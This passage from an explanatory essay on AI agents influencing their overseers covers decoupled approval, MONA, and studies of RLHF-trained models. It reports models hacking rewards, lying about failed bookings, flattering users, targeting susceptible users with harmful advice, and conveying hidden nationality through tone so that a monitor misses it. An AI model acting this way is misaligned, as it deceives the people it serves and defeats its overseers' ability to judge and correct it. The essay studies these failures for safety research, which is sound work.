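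An imagined overseer given longer to think would catch some mistakes but might make others. Christiano worries that someone who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced they live in a simulation. He thinks a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would be much safer, partly because the result is easier to predict.

### Decoupled approval

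In practice, overseers usually rate an action after the agent has taken it, so the action may affect its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes *decoupled approval*, in which the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

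Suppose an agent can either do its job, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the overseer rates the action the agent takes, pressing the button gets 10 and doing the job gets 1, so training favors the button. With decoupled approval, the overseer rates an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes. If the agent has pressed the button, the job would be rated 11 and the button 10. If it hasn't, they would be rated 1 and 0. The job is rated one point higher in both cases, so training favors the job.

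More generally, let $c$ be the amount that the agent's action adds to the rating and $k$ the action it asks about. Training shifts the policy in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(k\mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely, in proportion to the rating. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the part of the shift due to tampering averages out:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c\,\nabla \log \pi(k\mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(k\mid s)\right] = 0$$

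Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by pushing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

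| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. Those agents never went out of their way to tamper, but they tampered when gathering apples took them near the blocks. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The gap was similar with a different learning algorithm, where agents tampered in 26 percent of episodes under ordinary approval and 12 percent under decoupled approval. The agent trained against a detector learned to nudge both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent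 of episodes.

The ratings in this experiment came from a neural network rather than a person. Uesato and colleagues had trained the network in advance on the true rewards, so its ratings already reflected each action's long-term value. A human rater would have to imagine the results of actions the agent never took, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps.

The proof also assumes that tampering affects all ratings equally. Cheering Alice up might do that, if a good mood adds a star to everything. Persuading her that burgers are healthy raises her rating of burgers but not of salads. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings *self-aggrandizing*, and acknowledge that such actions break the assumption.

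In the button example, suppose pressing the button adds 10 only to ratings of the button. If the agent presses it with probability $p$, a question about the button gets an average rating of $10p$, and a question about the job still gets 1. Training favors the job if $p$ is below 10 percent and the button if $p$ is above 10 percent. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the protection could hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, though they don't prove this. Lasting persuasion is harder to tolerate than a button press because a single success can affect every later rating.

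### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a related idea to language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action to maximize

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards have no effect on the training of earlier actions. The overseer must also base $r^A$ on what she expects to happen, not on what the agent's action turned out to cause.

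In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent received the same rewards for each step, but its training gave it no incentive to write tests that would make its later work easier. For the sorting problem, its code called Python's sorting function. Its measured reward was lower than the ordinary agent's, but its code did better on tests that neither agent had written.

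In the second experiment, the agent summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided each one from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent roughly reached that limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none.

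They also used a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents learned to block the camera under ordinary training but behaved as intended under MONA. Even an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training unlearned the trick under MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between the two methods on this grid and began testing approval that a model learns.

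These results concern plans that need several steps. A MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it receives for its present action. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in the same theorem that rules out an incentive to control later states and rewards. MONA rewards flattery if it immediately wins a high rating. Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it may help her understand the action, but the agent can also use the explanation to persuade her, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that allowing explanations makes this kind of failure more likely.

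The protection therefore depends heavily on what counts as a step. If Alice rates each message separately, an assistant has no incentive to spread a manipulation over ten messages. It can have that incentive if she rates whole conversations, because all ten messages then belong to one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the agent can't have an unacceptably dangerous effect within one, but they expect this to become a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems.

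The protection also weakens when approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the approval given to the agent's summary was the score that decision earned. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because the fixed model responded to it. Alice would make the same mistake if she rated each month's advice by how the month went, since soothing her makes the month pleasant. Liang and colleagues, whom Farquhar and colleagues discuss, recommend showing overseers simulated outcomes to reduce flattery. That might help Alice recognize a single compliment as flattery, but it could restore the agent's incentive to arrange the outcomes she will see.

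### Actions too new to judge

Demski's other main problem with approval direction is that approval-directed agents have to compete with agents that plan ahead. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because the overseer would not have seen its value in advance. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most failures.

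MONA agents can still outperform their overseers. Suppose $r^A$ is the reward the overseer would expect to earn if she took over after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent earns at least as much as she would from any starting point, because it chooses the action that would be best if she then continued as usual. But this improves on her policy by only one step, so a plan that pays off only after several moves she wouldn't make gets no credit.

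The overseer could hand the judgment to better-informed people, for example by opening a prediction market on how well each action will turn out. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the loan case, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve a trick she hadn't noticed.

Unfamiliar actions are a safety problem as well as a limit on performance. Alice can reject a manipulation only if she recognizes it as one. She would object to a plan described as "wear down her concern about salt", but she might see nothing wrong with reordering a menu or mentioning her blood pressure slightly less often. An overseer who rejected everything she didn't fully understand would be safer, but her assistant would be much less useful.

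### Acting for imagined approval

Human pride may work the same way. A researcher might be proud of her honesty largely because a teacher she admires prizes it. She would love the teacher's praise and could win it by faking a record of honesty. But the idea repels her as soon as she considers it, because she imagines the teacher disapproving of the plan now. How the real teacher would react after being fooled hardly matters to her.

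In this account, the brain has an innate drive that makes it pleasant to imagine an admired person's approval, and the imagined teacher judges the researcher's plans much as present-day Alice judges her assistant's. If that is right, people show that a generally intelligent agent can have the device, which a grid of rocks and diamonds can't show. But the drive doesn't always prevail, since proud people sometimes deceive those they admire. The account also includes no method for building such a drive into an AI system.

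One objection is that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. The teacher may be dead or may never have held the views her student attributes to her, and people also model themselves on fictional characters.

A second objection is that an approval-directed agent's capability is limited by what its overseer knows. If a plan relies on physics the overseer has never heard of, the agent's imagined version of her can't judge it. People who seek the approval of others may face a similar limit, which may be partly why some of the most capable of them go into mathematics, where others can check their work, rather than philosophy or long-term strategy.

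The reply is that pride governs conduct more than it governs technical judgment. A physicist can ask whether her old teacher would approve of falsifying data without asking what the teacher would think of string theory. I find this persuasive for gross deception, which an admired person would recognize in any field. I find it less persuasive for influence that nobody has learned to recognize yet, and the second objection still applies to the technical part of the work.

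### Retraining on an overseer who has already changed

The obvious way to correct a model of Alice is to keep collecting her ratings and retrain the model on them. This works as long as the agent hasn't influenced her in the meantime, but the agent can influence her even when it has no incentive to.

In the earlier example, Alice would rate the assistant at 0.7 for encouraging her and 0.2 for soothing her. If the assistant's model of her is slightly unreliable, it might soothe her by mistake on one day in twenty, and each of those days might raise her real rating of soothing by 0.03. After 17 such days, which would take about 340 days in total, she would rate soothing at 0.71, higher than encouragement. If the developers then retrain the model on her latest ratings, an assistant that follows those ratings perfectly will soothe her every day.

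Judging with the current evaluator gives no protection at this point, because that evaluator is now the influenced Alice. The agent that ignores coming changes to its reward function has the same weakness. It doesn't resist any change, so it accepts the user's correction in the grid, but it would also accept a change made by mistake or caused by its own earlier actions.

If the developers kept the original model instead, the assistant would never learn that Alice has become a vegetarian, and it would keep repeating the model's original errors. Christiano suggests that in high-stakes settings Arthur should sometimes consult the real Hugh even when he correctly predicts what Hugh wants, so that he will also ask when his prediction is wrong. Consulting Alice would reveal errors in the model of her, but after a year of occasional soothing she would sincerely confirm the new ratings.

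## What experiments with language models and users have found

The theory doesn't establish whether training would produce manipulative behavior, or whether real people are as easy to change as Bob. To find out, researchers have trained language models on ratings and studied how chatbots affect the people who talk to them.

These two kinds of study support different conclusions. A model can learn to flatter users without changing their beliefs or preferences, so its output alone doesn't show that either changed.

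### Models trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users because using real people would have been expensive and, given the topics, ethically doubtful. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers then trained it to respond more like its best-rated responses and less like its worst-rated ones.

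Williams and colleagues set up four situations:

- Users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rated it highly if it encouraged them.
- Users asked about politics and rated the chatbot highly if it agreed with them.
- Users asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

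Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence. The political chatbot, which had often agreed with users from the start, came to endorse even extreme views. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, talked users out of the trip, or carried on as if nothing had happened. The advice model left out the drawbacks, and its users chose the harmful option much more often.

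The therapy and political results show only flattering output, because the users already had the desires and opinions that the model endorsed. The booking assistant's lies are judgment tampering, much like the CUDA agent's silent log. The advice setting comes closest to changing a person, but Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic. The user was also a language model following a prompt, so the study is evidence of what models learn in training, not of how people respond.

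### Targeting the 2 percent

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group who rewarded good advice. A short background text gave clues about each user's character. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the text didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, as long as some other trait distinguished them.

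Because the model reads about each user before it answers, it can please everyone by encouraging drug use only with the two users in a hundred who like it. If it had to treat all users alike, that encouragement would annoy the other 98. Developers want such training to make models adapt to each user, but here the model also adapts to users whose ratings reward harmful answers.

The problem is hard to detect because a developer who samples conversations at random will mostly see good advice. After training in which 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as before on standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter people excessively.

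Paid evaluators are somewhat safer from this kind of targeting than users whose chatbot remembers them. A model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

The obvious remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. When they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, the therapy chatbot stayed almost as harmful, even though its scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests improved. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking assistant lied less and instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to notice. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that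 remained.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior, but the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the models weren't noticeably more harmful. Their results therefore don't test the prediction that influence becomes advantageous at longer horizons.

### Evaluators who approve more and judge worse

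Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's output on two tasks where the researchers could check the answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students who knew Python ten minutes to judge each program, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

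RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts a great deal:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from people's verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
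| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the training in the first row, the evaluators misjudged more than half of the answers, which is worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones, so the errors weren't due to laziness.

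Before RLHF, the question-answering model often undermined its own argument, for instance by starting to defend one answer and ending up defending the other. Afterward, it argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them.

The programming result partly reflects how Wen and colleagues designed the reward. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they observed how evaluators check code, then rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans. The model learned to pass a shallow check, and people who checked in much the same way then approved its work. The question-answering results don't depend on this reward.

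Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The results from Wen and colleagues are evidence that models can tamper with real people's judgment, and they agree with the theory of evaluators who see only part of what an agent does. The evaluators' beliefs about the work changed, but they still wanted to reach the right verdict, and an answer key would have corrected them. The models were small by current standards, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more skilled evaluators would have been harder to mislead.

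### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

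The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its account doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

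Williams and colleagues had to assume that some people's ratings reward bad behavior, and this episode supports that assumption with real ratings. It also shows flattering output on a large scale, but OpenAI's account doesn't measure whether users' beliefs or preferences changed during those few days.

According to OpenAI's earlier post about the same update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who enjoy flattery at first and later resent it, but not with someone like Alice, whose assistant has made her permanently content.

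### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Stanford researchers Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two experiments on the social effects of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues added a third when they published the work in *Science* in 2026.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often AI endorses users' actions, testing 11 models between March and August 2025. Across these models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average. Developers have since released newer models.

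In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the difference in ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, between participants who got the sycophantic version and those who got the other one.

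| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply presented as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

A warmer tone made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. The effects were stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and this omission may explain part of their influence.

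Participants liked the sycophantic version better. In the live chat, they rated its quality 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more.

An important weakness of the live experiment is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues instructed the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other chatbot to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The 1.03-point difference could therefore come from flattery, criticism, or both, and users may have preferred the sycophantic version partly because they disliked being scolded. Either way, training on such ratings would favor the sycophantic version.

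These experiments show that real people's judgments changed, but it is less clear whether their preferences did too. Someone who comes to believe they did nothing wrong has less reason to apologize, even if they care about the friendship as much as before. In the live experiment, nobody established who was in the right, so the new beliefs weren't necessarily false. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation and didn't observe whether anyone went on to apologize.

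### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, leave them with value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*, with the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the person afterward.

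Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

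The distortion usually started with the user. People asked Claude to confirm a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude did, and they built on the answer. Claude less often fabricated something outright.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, someone appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018 percent, someone appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted.

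These figures are rough because another version of Claude did the classifying. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where the harm seemed to have happened, users who had adopted a distorted belief still gave above-average ratings. Users who had acted against their values or taken on judgments that weren't their own gave ratings well below average and often expressed regret.

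This difference is expected if the ratings depend on whether people notice the problem. But the method itself produces part of it, because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret to identify some of the harmful cases. It also isn't clear that users liked the distortion itself, since they rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative answer without it.

Developers don't have to train on such ratings directly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model* (the part of RLHF that predicts people's choices) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The share of disempowering answers chosen didn't change much as the number of options grew. The preference model didn't correct the tendency in the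 raw ratings, but it didn't show that tendency either, which makes the incentive look weaker than Williams and colleagues' results alone would suggest.

### How persuasive the models are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly measured how far a model could move a person's opinion if it tried. Other studies so far provide little evidence on this. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

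The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with more than 1,000 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
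|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During coaching, debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. No individual persuader clearly did better than the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

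Much of the AI's persuasive lead over the coached debaters came from how much it wrote. It produced about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. This suggests that an overseer who lets an agent explain itself before she rates it could partly protect her judgment by keeping the explanations short. But even with these limits, the AI was as persuasive as a coached championship debater.

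In a further experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This matters because donating costs people money, while most of the other evidence consists of ratings and stated intentions.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people, mainly by giving them information. A shift in someone's support for a policy could reflect a new belief about its effects or a change in what they care about, and the study's scale doesn't separate the two. The AI also wasn't rewarded for the participants' opinion of it. The study therefore shows that current models can influence an overseer, but it doesn't show that they tend to do so when training rewards it.

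### Planned and selected manipulation

The therapy chatbot picks out vulnerable people and treats them differently, but training can produce this behavior without any strategy in the model. When a model happens to produce a behavior that scores well, training *selects* that behavior by making it more likely. A model *plans* a manipulation when it predicts that a response will change someone's wants or beliefs and chooses the response for that reason.

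The harmful behavior that Williams and colleagues found arose, at least initially, through selection. With their method, new behavior arises only through random variation in the model's answers, and the model didn't write out any reasoning during training. Selection can also explain the targeting, because encouragement earned high ratings after some background texts and low ratings after others.

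Williams and colleagues then let a trained therapy model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often expressed willingness to deceive users for the users' own good. In rare cases it stated a harmful motive outright. This reasoning might be a plan, or it might be a rationalization, in which the model already favors the answer that training rewarded and produces reasons that lead to it. Williams and colleagues lean toward rationalization for most of what they saw, but they don't draw a firm conclusion because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

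Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF. The two kinds of misleading output may therefore differ internally, but a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has no plan to mislead people.

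A better test would be to change which tactic works. If the booking assistant lies because it expects to get away with it, it should stop as soon as it learns that the user will see every error message, whereas a habit of lying should continue until further training removes it. The assistant that switched from lying to discouraging users doesn't show this immediate change, because it learned the new tactic through training with the filter.

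Manipulation that training selected for still harms people who act on bad advice, even if the chatbot had no plan to manipulate them. But whether the model plans affects the remedy. Developers can discourage a selected behavior by changing what they reward, as Wen and colleagues did by rewarding correctness, or by changing which consequences affect the reward, as MONA and decoupled approval do. A model that plans could look for another way to influence its overseer, including one that never came up in training.

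### Preference change over months

A study would have to follow the same people over time to show preference tampering of the kind in Alice's story. Researchers would record what the participants wanted at the start and randomly assign them to one of two assistants. One would keep learning from their ratings, and the other would stay fixed. After several months, the researchers would compare how the two groups' preferences had changed.

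None of the studies discussed here measures this. The experiments on real people recorded only immediate effects.

Sharma and colleagues have data over a longer period, from conversations that users rated. Disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. But the users were not the same throughout. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to those models.

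Their method is also least able to detect the kind of change that matters most for Alice. They found no cases in the main sample where someone had clearly taken on value judgments that weren't their own. They caution that there may have been some, because they could identify such a case only if the person recognized the harm in the same conversation. They would miss Alice's case because she sincerely endorses her new preferences.

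A long study would face the same problem unless it recorded people's preferences before they started using the assistant. It would also need to give participants accurate information at the end, to see which changes reflected only mistaken beliefs. It would then need to measure their preferences again after they had stopped using the assistant. Even then, the unchanging assistant could influence its group, because a chatbot can flatter people even after it has stopped learning. A third group with no assistant would help, although its members would probably spend some of the time on social media, which could also influence them.

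## Which version of a person's preferences should count

Even a perfect long-term study would show only that an assistant had changed what its users want. Someone would still have to decide whether the change was bad. Before training, developers also have to choose which version of the user the agent should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice and conclude that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

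### Banning all influence

In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to influence users. They mostly wanted to make their own decisions, or wanted the AI to be neutral. They were objecting to advocacy, which is much narrower than influence, since even a neutral answer can change someone's mind, and people often ask questions for that reason. Some people would like the simplest rule, that AI shouldn't influence its users at all, but it would prohibit those neutral answers as well.

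A ban on all influence would also rule out tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people.

People's preferences also change when an AI agent does nothing to influence them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt changes in people's surroundings among the causes of changing values. Advertisements, friends and habit will go on shaping what Alice likes to eat even if her assistant never mentions food.

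For education, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the system's influence with a human tutor's. This comparison works where a person already does the same job, because it permits the changes an ordinary teacher would cause. It is less helpful for an assistant that someone talks to all day, since few people have had a human equivalent.

### Whose ratings to add up

Under the real-time objective, Bob rates each step using the preferences he has at that step, so the agent is rewarded for converting him to conspiracy theories. The alternatives use the ratings of another version of him. Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the rating that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$. The person starts in state $\theta_0$ and ends in state $\theta_H$, and $\pi_{noop}$ is the policy of doing nothing.

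| Objective | What the agent maximizes | Appeal | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People often judge better in hindsight | Bob, after a single step |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Changing the judge gains nothing | Derek, who gets the life he wanted and dislikes it |
| Natural-shift reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{noop})\,R_\theta(t)$ | The person can still change on their own | Derek again, and the clickbait reader |
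| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that leave the person's natural evolution unchanged | It rules out influence | Diana, who never gets a nudge to exercise |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | Someone's best self does the judging | Any case where people dispute which self is best |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every version likes at least as much as inaction | No version loses by the agent's existence | Charlie, who becomes anxious about water |

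(The eighth objective looks only one step ahead, and the clickbait recommender already showed how that can fail.)

*Natural-shift reward* uses the ratings that the person would have given at each step if the agent had done nothing. It fails with clickbait because a reader who saw only ordinary news would never become disillusioned and would keep rating clickbait highly. The recommender therefore serves clickbait indefinitely to a real reader who has stopped trusting it. Under this objective, a tutor also gets no credit for an interest that the pupil would never have developed alone.

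*Constrained real-time reward* avoids these problems by allowing only policies that leave the person's development unchanged. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only such policy is to do nothing. Since a cognitive state can include beliefs, even correcting a user's mistake about a train time might break the constraint.

*Privileged reward* requires someone to pick the right version of the person. In one well-known proposal, from 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested using what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Developers can't put Alice in that state and ask her. They could try to infer her ideal preferences from her ordinary choices, but they would need to know how her biases affect those choices, and Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that biases can't in general be learned from behavior.

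Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, *ParetoUD*, is short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total that version $\theta$ of the person would give to policy $\pi$. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one for which any passing alternative that is better for one version of the person is worse for another. The agent may influence the person if every version of them would accept it. This rule also gives the right answer when the person's original and influenced selves both prefer the agent to do nothing, which the real-time objective got wrong.

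The main weakness that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is that the agent is too cautious. Bob's natural self objects to conspiracy theories and Diana's tired self objects to nudges, so the agent has to leave both of them alone. The researchers suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build the system.

One of their appendix examples shows a different weakness. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but thinks he should drink two, and he always drinks one unit less than his target. An AI system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. The original Charlie would rate drinking two units at 0, up from -1 for drinking one, but the anxious Charlie who drinks two rates it at -5. Yet they list making him anxious as the best policy under ParetoUD, and mark the result as hard to assess. The policy passes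 because each version of Charlie compares more water with less while taking its own level of anxiety as given. The comparison therefore leaves out the harm of becoming anxious, so a rule that is supposed to harm no version of Charlie makes his life worse.

### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet he will dislike it, with a reward of -10 per step.

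Suppose ambitious Derek would rate each step as a poet at +10, and both versions of him rate his present life at 0. An agent that maximizes initial reward counts ten steps of poetry as +100, so it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the Derek who lives through those steps would count them as -100.

The agent scores well because Derek is a poet. His dislike of being one is a side effect that does not raise its score. Freezing the preferences an agent serves therefore removes its reason to change the person, but its actions can still change him. Natural-shift reward fails in the same way, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if the agent had left him alone, so every rating comes from ambitious Derek.

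If the objective is final reward, the best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then let him stop. Once he stops, he regains his old ambition and approves of the years of writing that he disliked at the time.

Someone could defend pushing Derek into poetry. He never thought it would make him happy, so his unhappiness doesn't show that he was mistaken about what he wanted, and a friend who helped him write might be taking him seriously. Carroll and colleagues reply that it seems wrong to lead someone into constant dissatisfaction for a goal he no longer holds. Their reply is more convincing against an agent that pushes him for years than against one that gets him started and then listens to him. An objective that uses only one version of Derek's preferences throughout doesn't distinguish between these agents.

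### Locking in early preferences

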